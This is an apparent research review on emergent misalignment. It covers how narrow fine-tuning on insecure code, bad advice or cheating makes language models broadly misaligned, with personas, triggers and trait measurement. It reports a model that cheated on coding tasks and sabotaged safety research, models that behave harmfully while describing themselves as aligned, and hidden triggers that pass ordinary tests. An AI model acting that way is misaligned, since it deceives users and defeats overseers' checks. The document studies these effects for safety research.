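Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models didn't become broadly misaligned in the original tests. The code alone therefore can't explain the effect, and the reason for writing it seems to matter.

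Marks and colleagues describe a similar result for cheating on coding tasks. A Claude model trained to cheat also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination, but not when the training prompts explicitly asked it to cheat. They compare this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

We would expect this if fine-tuning switches personas, because insecure code is poor evidence of a bad character when a teacher has requested it. But the comparison with a child also fits alteration, since the child who learns to bully and the child who acts in the play each remain the same person. The control shows that the meaning of the examples affects what the model learns, which is consistent with both readings.

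The control also fails in some models. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on both datasets. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after the ordinary insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after the educational version, which was expected to produce less misalignment but, if anything, produced more.

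Leaving the weights unchanged gives a cleaner test of whether the model draws conclusions about a character. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight pieces of bad advice into a prompt, either as the assistant's own earlier answers or as documents. The rate of misaligned answers was higher when the assistant appeared to have given the advice than when the same advice appeared in documents, by 30 percentage points for risky financial advice and 32 points for advice on extreme sports. So a model can start behaving like a different character without fine-tuning, depending on who seems to be speaking. This makes it more plausible that fine-tuning also switches characters, though training could have other effects too.

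### Comparing features before and after training

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) looked inside GPT-4o for what fine-tuning had changed. It first showed that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects made the model broadly misaligned, as training on insecure code had. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

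They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's activations into a large number of features, few of which are active at once. People can often interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it most. The comparison had four steps:

1. Run the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and record how active each of 2.1 million features is.
2. Select the 1,000 features with some of the largest increases.
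3. Add each feature artificially to the original model and see whether it causes misaligned answers, then subtract it from the fine-tuned models and see whether they improve.
4. Interpret the features with the strongest effects by reading the text that activates them.

The strongest feature, "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models better behaved. Its increase after training also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Several other strong features were related to sarcasm.

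Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four open models. Adding a single feature made the models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the earlier suggestion that models learn which bad traits go together partly from fictional villains.

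These results are good evidence that training uses something the model already had, but weaker evidence that it does nothing else. Wang and colleagues built their tool from text used in pre-training, so it was well suited to finding characters from that text and poorly suited to finding anything new. An existing feature could also be part of one individual rather than a separate character. If Anna has always had a spiteful side and a bad year brings it out, we wouldn't say that somebody else had taken her place.

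Different training data led to different kinds of misbehavior, not to a single villainous persona. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. None of these patterns matched the effect of any single feature.

Nadaf tested whether the persona is necessary for training on bad advice to cause misalignment. Before any harmful training, he had the model read identical answers after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless or as cautious, and used the difference in activations to define a small set of persona directions. When he removed these directions throughout training on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the model without that training produced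 misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

But removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. If we kept Anna out of the bluffing course and she stayed kind, we wouldn't learn whether bluffing makes people unkind. Nadaf also found, more usefully, that spreading the same amount of bad data over four subjects caused more misalignment than concentrating it in one. Switching predicts this, because someone who gives bad advice about medicine, money, sport and code is more likely to be a bad character than someone who is wrong only about medicine. All of these results come from one model.

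### The case against a complete switch

Li, Dai and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that misalignment spreads from the training data to similar prompts, and that talk of an evil persona obscures this. Before training, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt in the model's activations. After training, answers to the closer prompts were more evil, with an average rank correlation of −.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead prompted a model to act as an evil character, distance made no difference.

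Li and colleagues calculated this correlation after averaging scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, so distance probably predicts the answer to any single prompt less well. With the advice datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more opportunity to say something evil. But the same pattern appeared with insecure code, where the closer prompts weren't more open-ended.

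They also found that the direction of change inside the model depends on the training data. Bad medical and bad financial advice changed one model in similar directions, with a similarity of .77 out of a possible 1. The similarity between bad medical advice and insecure code was −.04. If those two datasets had switched the model to the same villainous persona, the directions should have been much closer.

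This is evidence against a complete switch to one character, but weaker evidence against a partial switch to a range of characters. A prompt to "be evil" applies to the whole conversation, whereas 6,000 examples of bad medical advice mostly show how the Assistant behaves when someone asks for advice. We might expect a persona learned from such examples to appear more often in similar conversations.

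Other researchers have asked whether a model can learn the bad behaviour without becoming worse in general. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule for one dataset and found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned. Soligo and colleagues argue that broad misalignment is easier to produce than misalignment on one task. These results suggest that training produces a general change more easily than a narrow one, as we would expect if the model already had a suitable persona or a common cause for several traits. But Schreiber and Goldstein got several models to learn the narrow behaviour without the broad misalignment simply by stopping training early.

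### Whether the new persona is consistent

If fine-tuning replaced the Assistant with another character, we might expect the model's description of itself to match its behaviour. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026). They trained copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six datasets and asked each copy 350 questions, ten times each. The table shows the share of questions that got at least one harmful answer, and how often the model said it was more like a misaligned AI than an aligned one.

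| Training data | At least one harmful answer in ten | Identifies with the misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports and bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The researchers call the first three models "coherent" and the others "inverted". The difference also appeared when a model had to pick its own answer out of two. The financial model recognised 99% of its very harmful answers, while the insecure-code model recognised only 14% of its very harmful answers but 97% of its harmless ones.

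The inverted models seem to be a problem for switching, since they behaved harmfully without describing themselves that way. In a preliminary analysis of the activations, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were also almost unrelated in every model, including the coherent ones. So it may be possible to change one without the other.

However, a programmer who hides security holes from customers would probably also claim to be trustworthy, so an inverted model could be consistently portraying a dishonest character. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code had its largest effect on deception. To test this interpretation, we would need questions that a liar and a sincere but harmful assistant would answer differently. Asking the model to choose between two descriptions of an AI doesn't distinguish them.

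The harmful answers were also less frequent than the table might suggest. If a model has a 10% chance of giving a harmful answer each time, and this is the same for every question, it will give at least one in ten attempts to 65% of the questions:

1 − .9¹⁰ = .65

The insecure-code model could therefore have behaved well nine times out of ten, in which case its description of itself was mostly right.

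### Misbehaviour that needs a trigger

A model can also behave well in every ordinary test and still be misaligned in a particular context. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to "How do I make a quick buck?", but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making one in the maritime industry. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, the rate was 8.7%, compared with zero for a road trip.

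The effect was larger with insecure code. The researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and tested the models with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time without the instruction, but 25% of the time with it.

They also retested the control in which users ask for insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 models trained on it behaved well on the usual questions, as in the original study, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect.

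These are if-then signatures of the kind Mischel described, and an average over ordinary conversations would miss them. Anna learned to bluff in negotiations and went on doing the same thing there, but these models' misbehaviour spread to new kinds while staying within its context. They learned to poison fish recipes and then gave other kinds of bad advice in conversations about the sea.

### Training in a good direction

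Narrow training can also improve a model broadly. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, started with a small Mistral model that followed almost any request and gave unsafe answers more than 90% of the time. They trained each copy on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe responses to requests about one kind of harm, either harassment or illegal acts. The copies also became safer in categories that the researchers had removed from the training data, such as misinformation. Even the worst copy gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original on a general safety test.

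Learning to refuse could explain this without any change of persona, since a refusal to help with harassment looks much like a refusal to help with a weapon. So the researchers based the safe answers on four different sets of principles. One set was for judging actions by their consequences, one by moral rules and one by virtues, and the last required the AI to be subordinate to humans. The researchers then asked each copy whether it agreed with 360 statements about ethics.

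Copies trained on the consequentialist answers agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with rule-based ones, and copies trained on the rule-based answers did the opposite. A general habit of refusing wouldn't produce this difference. The other two sets are less informative. The original model already agreed with statements about virtue, and the "subordinate" copies matched their principles least well, partly because one version hedged so much.

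The results suggest that training can bring out one of several good characters, along with beliefs that usually go with it. But the safe answers may have included some of the reasoning behind each set of principles, so the copies could have learned a way of arguing and applied it to the test. That would be more like Anna learning from an ethics book than someone else taking her job.

### Why a little good data can undo the change

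Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

This does not prove that fine-tuning switches between personas. Bringing back an existing persona should take less training than rebuilding a character, but 120 examples would not be enough if training selected personas by weighing every example equally. Suppose each insecure answer doubles the odds that the Assistant is malicious and each secure answer halves them. After 6,000 insecure answers and 120 secure ones, the odds would still have doubled a net 5,880 times.

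The order of the examples clearly matters. The two datasets combined would be 98% insecure code. When Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code in one dataset, 75% insecure code was enough to cause mild misalignment. The recent examples must therefore count for more than the earlier ones. This could happen if the model switches easily between personas, or if the original training made only a shallow change that any further training would disturb.

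A misaligned model's quick recovery may come partly from irrelevant features of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The model recovered within 40 safe examples and seemed to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

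Recovery can also be incomplete. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model that recovered through health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one that recovered through secure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful conversations, after which it passed the usual tests but still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when asked for a Python string, compared with zero for the original model. If these models had simply switched back to their old personas, they should have lost both the insecure coding habit and the misaligned responses to Python requests.

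### Combining the three readings

A model can have several personas that each behave differently in different contexts, so the readings don't exclude one another. For any context, we can write:

rate of misbehaviour = sum over personas of (how often the persona appears × how often it misbehaves)

Switching changes how often each persona appears, and alteration changes how often a persona misbehaves. Either change can apply everywhere or only in some contexts. We can't tell from the overall rate of misbehavior which has happened. A model would misbehave 20% of the time if a villain who misbehaves 80% of the time appeared in a quarter of conversations, or if a single Assistant persona misbehaved in 20% of its answers.

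We could try to tell these apart by asking two questions in each conversation. After a bad first answer, a bad second answer would be 80% likely with the villain, while it might still be 20% likely with the single Assistant. But a model's earlier answers also influence its later ones, as the experiment with bad advice in the prompt showed. Looking for several bad traits in one long answer would be safer, though it has the same problem to a lesser degree.

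In one experiment that Dubiński and colleagues describe, a model switched persona only in a particular context. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 harmless answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format. Afterwards the model behaved normally unless a question asked for that format. When one did, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers 11% of the time. The model connected liking Wagner with cruelty because the two went together in one man, which is a fact about differences between people, and not because liking Wagner makes a person cruel.

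If a model is trained to lie in negotiations, we might therefore use between-person associations to guess how kind it will be in negotiations, and if-then signatures to guess whether it will be less kind elsewhere. Evidence on within-person change would be relevant to any changes the training makes to the Assistant itself, such as the habit of writing insecure code that remained after the rest of the misalignment was gone.

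## Measuring whether a model's traits move together under training

A correlation between traits across a model's personas only offers a prediction about how training will change those traits. To test the prediction, a researcher has to train the model and measure what changes. Many published correlations between language models' traits come from studies that involved no training, and readers can easily confuse these with correlations measured by training a model.

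### Three tables of correlations

There are at least three ways to fill in a table of how honesty, kindness and other traits go together in language models:

| Table | What the researcher compares | Closest human evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Across models | Different models, each tested in its normal state | Correlations across people |
| Across prompts | One model playing different personas or following different instructions | Correlations across people if each persona counts as a person, or across one person's days if the model does |
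| Across training runs | Copies of one model after different training | The effects of deliberately changing one trait |

A correlation across models may only reflect what developers want. A company that trains its models to be honest probably also trains them to be kind, which would produce a correlation even if neither trait affected the other, as promotion did among Anna's colleagues. The table across prompts gives the correlation between personas used in the selection formula, but it doesn't show whether training selects personas.

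Only the table across training runs directly measures the response to training. It needs two entries for each pair of traits, because either trait can be the one trained while the other is measured.

With a model, we can also compare the same individual with and without a particular kind of training, which no human study can do. We save a checkpoint, train one copy to lie and leave another alone. The two copies were identical until the training began. Once Anna has taken the bluffing course, we can't find out how kind she would have been without it, so we have to compare her with colleagues. Some of the difference between the model's copies may still be due to chance, because training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a model's answers can vary between attempts. We can repeat the training to see how much this matters.

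### Response bias in questionnaires

Most of the evidence from comparing models comes from human personality questionnaires. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-item Big Five inventory to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. They asked whether the models differed in their traits or only in response bias, a tendency to choose high or low numbers whatever the question.

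Their test uses the fact that agreeing with some items indicates more of a trait and agreeing with others indicates less. "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item for neuroticism, and "I keep my cool" is a reverse-keyed one. On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent's average answers should be:

forward items = trait + bias

reverse items = (6 − trait) + bias

Suppose two people have no bias. One has a neuroticism of 4, so she averages 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reverse ones. The other has a neuroticism of 2 and averages 2 and 4. Among people like these, the two averages have a negative correlation. Now suppose two models both have a neuroticism of 3, but one answers a point too high and the other a point too low. Their averages are 4 and 4 for one, and 2 and 2 for the other, which gives a positive correlation. If trait and bias are unrelated:

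covariance of the two averages = variance of bias − variance of trait

For neuroticism, the correlation was −.82 among people and +.68 among models. The share of these differences that comes from bias is the correlation plus 1, divided by 2, which is 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits, this share ranged from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models.

Response bias can create correlations between trait scores. Suppose honesty and kindness are unrelated across models, all the items are forward-keyed, and the same bias accounts for 85% of the variance in both scores. The scores will then correlate at .85. If half the items for each trait are reverse-keyed, the bias cancels out of each score and the false correlation disappears.

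The share for models can be high without every model having a large bias. If developers have trained their models to be similarly calm and agreeable, the traits vary little between models, and even a modest bias can account for most of the differences. The ten proprietary models had about as much bias as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but more on the other traits. At the other extreme, five small or mid-sized open models gave the same number for every item. Without those five, the correlations were still positive for all five traits.

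Other researchers have found that models have recognisable profiles. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models 157 questions from seven questionnaires, five times in Chinese and five times in English. A classifier could identify the model from its answers alone 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. When given only a record of which questions the model had failed to answer, it was right 67% to 78% of the time.

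This is compatible with Meyer and colleagues' finding that response bias is also stable within a model. We might recognise a model by its habit of choosing 4 rather than by its kindness. Shao and colleagues also found that traits such as agreeableness tended to contrast with dominance and harmful intent. But with nine models, a correlation has to reach about .67 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Asking each model ten times doesn't lower that threshold, because there are still only nine models.

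The profiles also depend on how researchers ask. In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that rewording the items changed models' answers, and that models' scores varied more than people's across repeated tests.

### Within-model and between-model effects

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, separated differences between models from changes within one model. They asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards four tasks, then had them do the tasks. One was a card game that measured risk-taking. The others measured whether a model gave in to someone who disagreed, how well its confidence matched its accuracy, and whether it made stereotyped word associations.

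Each model went through 54 conditions per task, which varied in their random settings, instructions and questions about opposite ways of doing the task. The table gives the average correlation between self-report and behaviour within one model. A positive number means the model tended to do what it had described.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honest confidence | .67 | .53 |
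| Resisting or giving in to disagreement | .47 | −.07 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | −.59 | −.66 |

Models' answers about disagreement stopped predicting their behavior once those answers were no longer in their context. A model that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them.

The researchers also fitted a within-between model like the one for typing speed, with all scores in standard units. For attitudes towards honest confidence, the coefficient was .47 within models and .14 between them. For neuroticism in the card game, it was close to zero within models and .63 between them, in the expected direction. Models that were more neurotic on average took fewer risks, but when a model rated itself as more neurotic than usual, its risk-taking hardly changed. Relationships within and between language models can therefore differ, as they can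 for people. The between-model figures come from only 11 models, so they are uncertain.

These correlations are between self-reports and behaviour, not between traits, and they come from changing prompts instead of weights. They still suggest a problem with using questionnaires to measure the effects of training. When Kocielnik and colleagues gave the models 30 personas, the models described themselves more consistently across conversations, but their behaviour did not match their descriptions any better. A model trained to be kinder might similarly learn to describe itself as kind without treating users differently.

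Several traits can also move together without further training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested the same model weights with and without an invented word in the instructions. With the word, all three dark traits rose from low levels to near the top of the scale, while agreeableness and conscientiousness fell.

### What training on one trait does to others

In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), a model showed evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts) after training on a dataset that contained only wrong answers to maths questions. The researchers trained models on this and other datasets meant to bring out such traits. For each trait they also built a persona vector, the difference between a model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't.

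We can't tell whether becoming more evil also made the model more sycophantic or the training caused each change separately, because the model was trained on wrong answers, which are not a trait. Another of Anthropic's methods, adding a trait's vector during training, could help. It makes the model acquire less of that trait, because the model no longer needs to change to fit the data. If adding only the evil vector also stopped sycophancy from rising, the two changes would probably have something in common.

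In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created an association between two behaviours. They trained two models on documents about invented characters, including one who loves owls and acacia trees. When they then fine-tuned the models to name the owl as their favourite animal, the models also named the acacia as their favourite tree. Across three characters and both models, the second behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. It never appeared after training on the documents alone or after the fine-tuning alone.

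This is strong evidence that when two behaviours go together in text, training a model on one can also change the other, as Africa and Irving suggested. But the documents gave each character both behaviours, so the association was much stronger than a correlation of .3 between honesty and kindness.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) provide the most complete table across training runs in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They tried to increase each of 24 traits in three models, using instructions, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, or reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. Each time, another model scored the answers on all 24 traits. The other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the targeted trait.

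The researchers then tried to predict which traits would move after fine-tuning. The best predictor was how traits shifted in other models fine-tuned on the same trait, which had a rank correlation of .71 with the actual shifts. The correlation was .58 for shifts from instructing the same model to show the trait, and .42 for shifts from reinforcement learning. So how other traits move depends partly on how the target trait is changed, as it might in a person.

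Predictions based on human trait correlations scored .32. This offers some support for using human data, but the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 supply the correlations, and the model's predictions without any theory did about as well, at roughly .35. Some predictions from human psychology were in the wrong direction. For example, training models to be cooperative made them less agreeable and more willing to help with harmful requests.

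In fine-tuning, the effect of training trait B on trait A was a poor predictor of the effect of training A on B, with a correlation of only .18. In reinforcement learning it was one of the better predictors, with a correlation of .56. If fine-tuning only selected personas with correlated traits, we would expect more symmetry. But Hunter and colleagues also found drift, where models changed in characteristic ways whatever trait the training targeted, and this could make the effects asymmetric. Suppose fine-tuning on any trait makes a model less kind but has no such side effect on its honesty. Training it to lie will then seem to reduce its kindness, while training it to be unkind won't reduce its honesty, even if the two traits are unrelated. Chance may also have contributed to the asymmetry, since the researchers ran each combination only once.

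### An experiment on honesty and kindness

We could test the selection formula more directly by measuring the personas and the effects of training in the same model. Suppose we have one checkpoint play 200 personas and find that honesty and kindness have a correlation of .3 among them. We use the standard deviation across personas as the unit for each trait. We then train some copies until they are one unit less honest than untrained copies, and others until they are one unit less kind. The explanations we have discussed predict different results:

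| Explanation | Change in kindness after training against honesty | Change in honesty after training against kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among personas | −.30 | −.30 |
| Training lowers one common cause, with equal effects on both traits | −1 | −1 |
| Honesty supports kindness with a weight of .6, but not the reverse | −.60 | 0 |
| Training changes each trait separately | 0 | 0 |

Suppose kindness falls by .60 in the copies trained to lie, but honesty falls by only .05 in the copies trained to be unkind. This would count against pure selection, which predicts a fall of .30 in both cases, and would fit a one-way influence much better.

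We would still have to check the training examples, because selection could also produce the fall of .60 if the lies were cruel. Judges could rate every example for both traits, and we could keep only lies about as kind as the honest answers. We should also check that the traits have a straight-line relationship among the 200 personas, as the formula assumes.

A fall of .30 in both directions would not prove selection either, since two traits that support each other with a weight of .3 would give the same result. Adding more traits makes the test stricter. Ten traits have 90 possible effects on one another, and if selection is the explanation, their 45 correlations must predict all 90.

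### Controls

Because of drift, we should measure every shift against copies trained on unrelated material of the same length and format, not just against untrained copies. Hahm and colleagues used a closer control. After one model had learned about the character who loves owls and acacias, they trained some copies to prefer cats or eagles instead. Across the three characters, copies trained on such alternatives showed the second behaviour in at most 10% of answers, compared with 49% to 93% for copies trained on the behaviour from the documents.

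Each kind of training also needs several runs with different random seeds, which are the numbers that determine its chance details. Suppose kindness varies between runs with a standard deviation of .15. If we compare one trained copy with one control, the standard error of the difference is:

√(.15² + .15²) = .21

A fall of .60 would be only 1.4 standard errors from the predicted .30, so chance could easily explain the difference. With five copies of each kind, the standard error is about .09, and the same fall would be more than three standard errors from the prediction.

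We should measure behaviour as well as self-description. For example, we could test honesty by seeing whether a model admits a mistake in its own code, and kindness by seeing how it treats a user who keeps misunderstanding. If we also use questionnaires, half the items should be reverse-keyed, because fine-tuning on questionnaire items, as Lulla and colleagues did, could change how readily a model agrees with any statement. That would look like a change in several traits at once.

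Judges can create false correlations too. A judge who notices a lie may give the answer a lower score for kindness, even if it is polite. Researchers could reduce this bias by measuring kindness in conversations that give the model no reason to lie, and by hiding from the judges which copy wrote each answer. For a similar reason, Hunter and colleagues removed test questions that also measured other traits.

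Finally, we need to test situations that the training didn't include. If we train a model to lie in negotiations, we should measure its honesty and kindness both in negotiations and in other conversations, such as when it teaches a child or comforts a user. Suppose kindness falls by 1.2 units in negotiations and not at all in an equal number of other conversations. The average fall is .60 units, the same as if kindness had fallen by .60 units everywhere.
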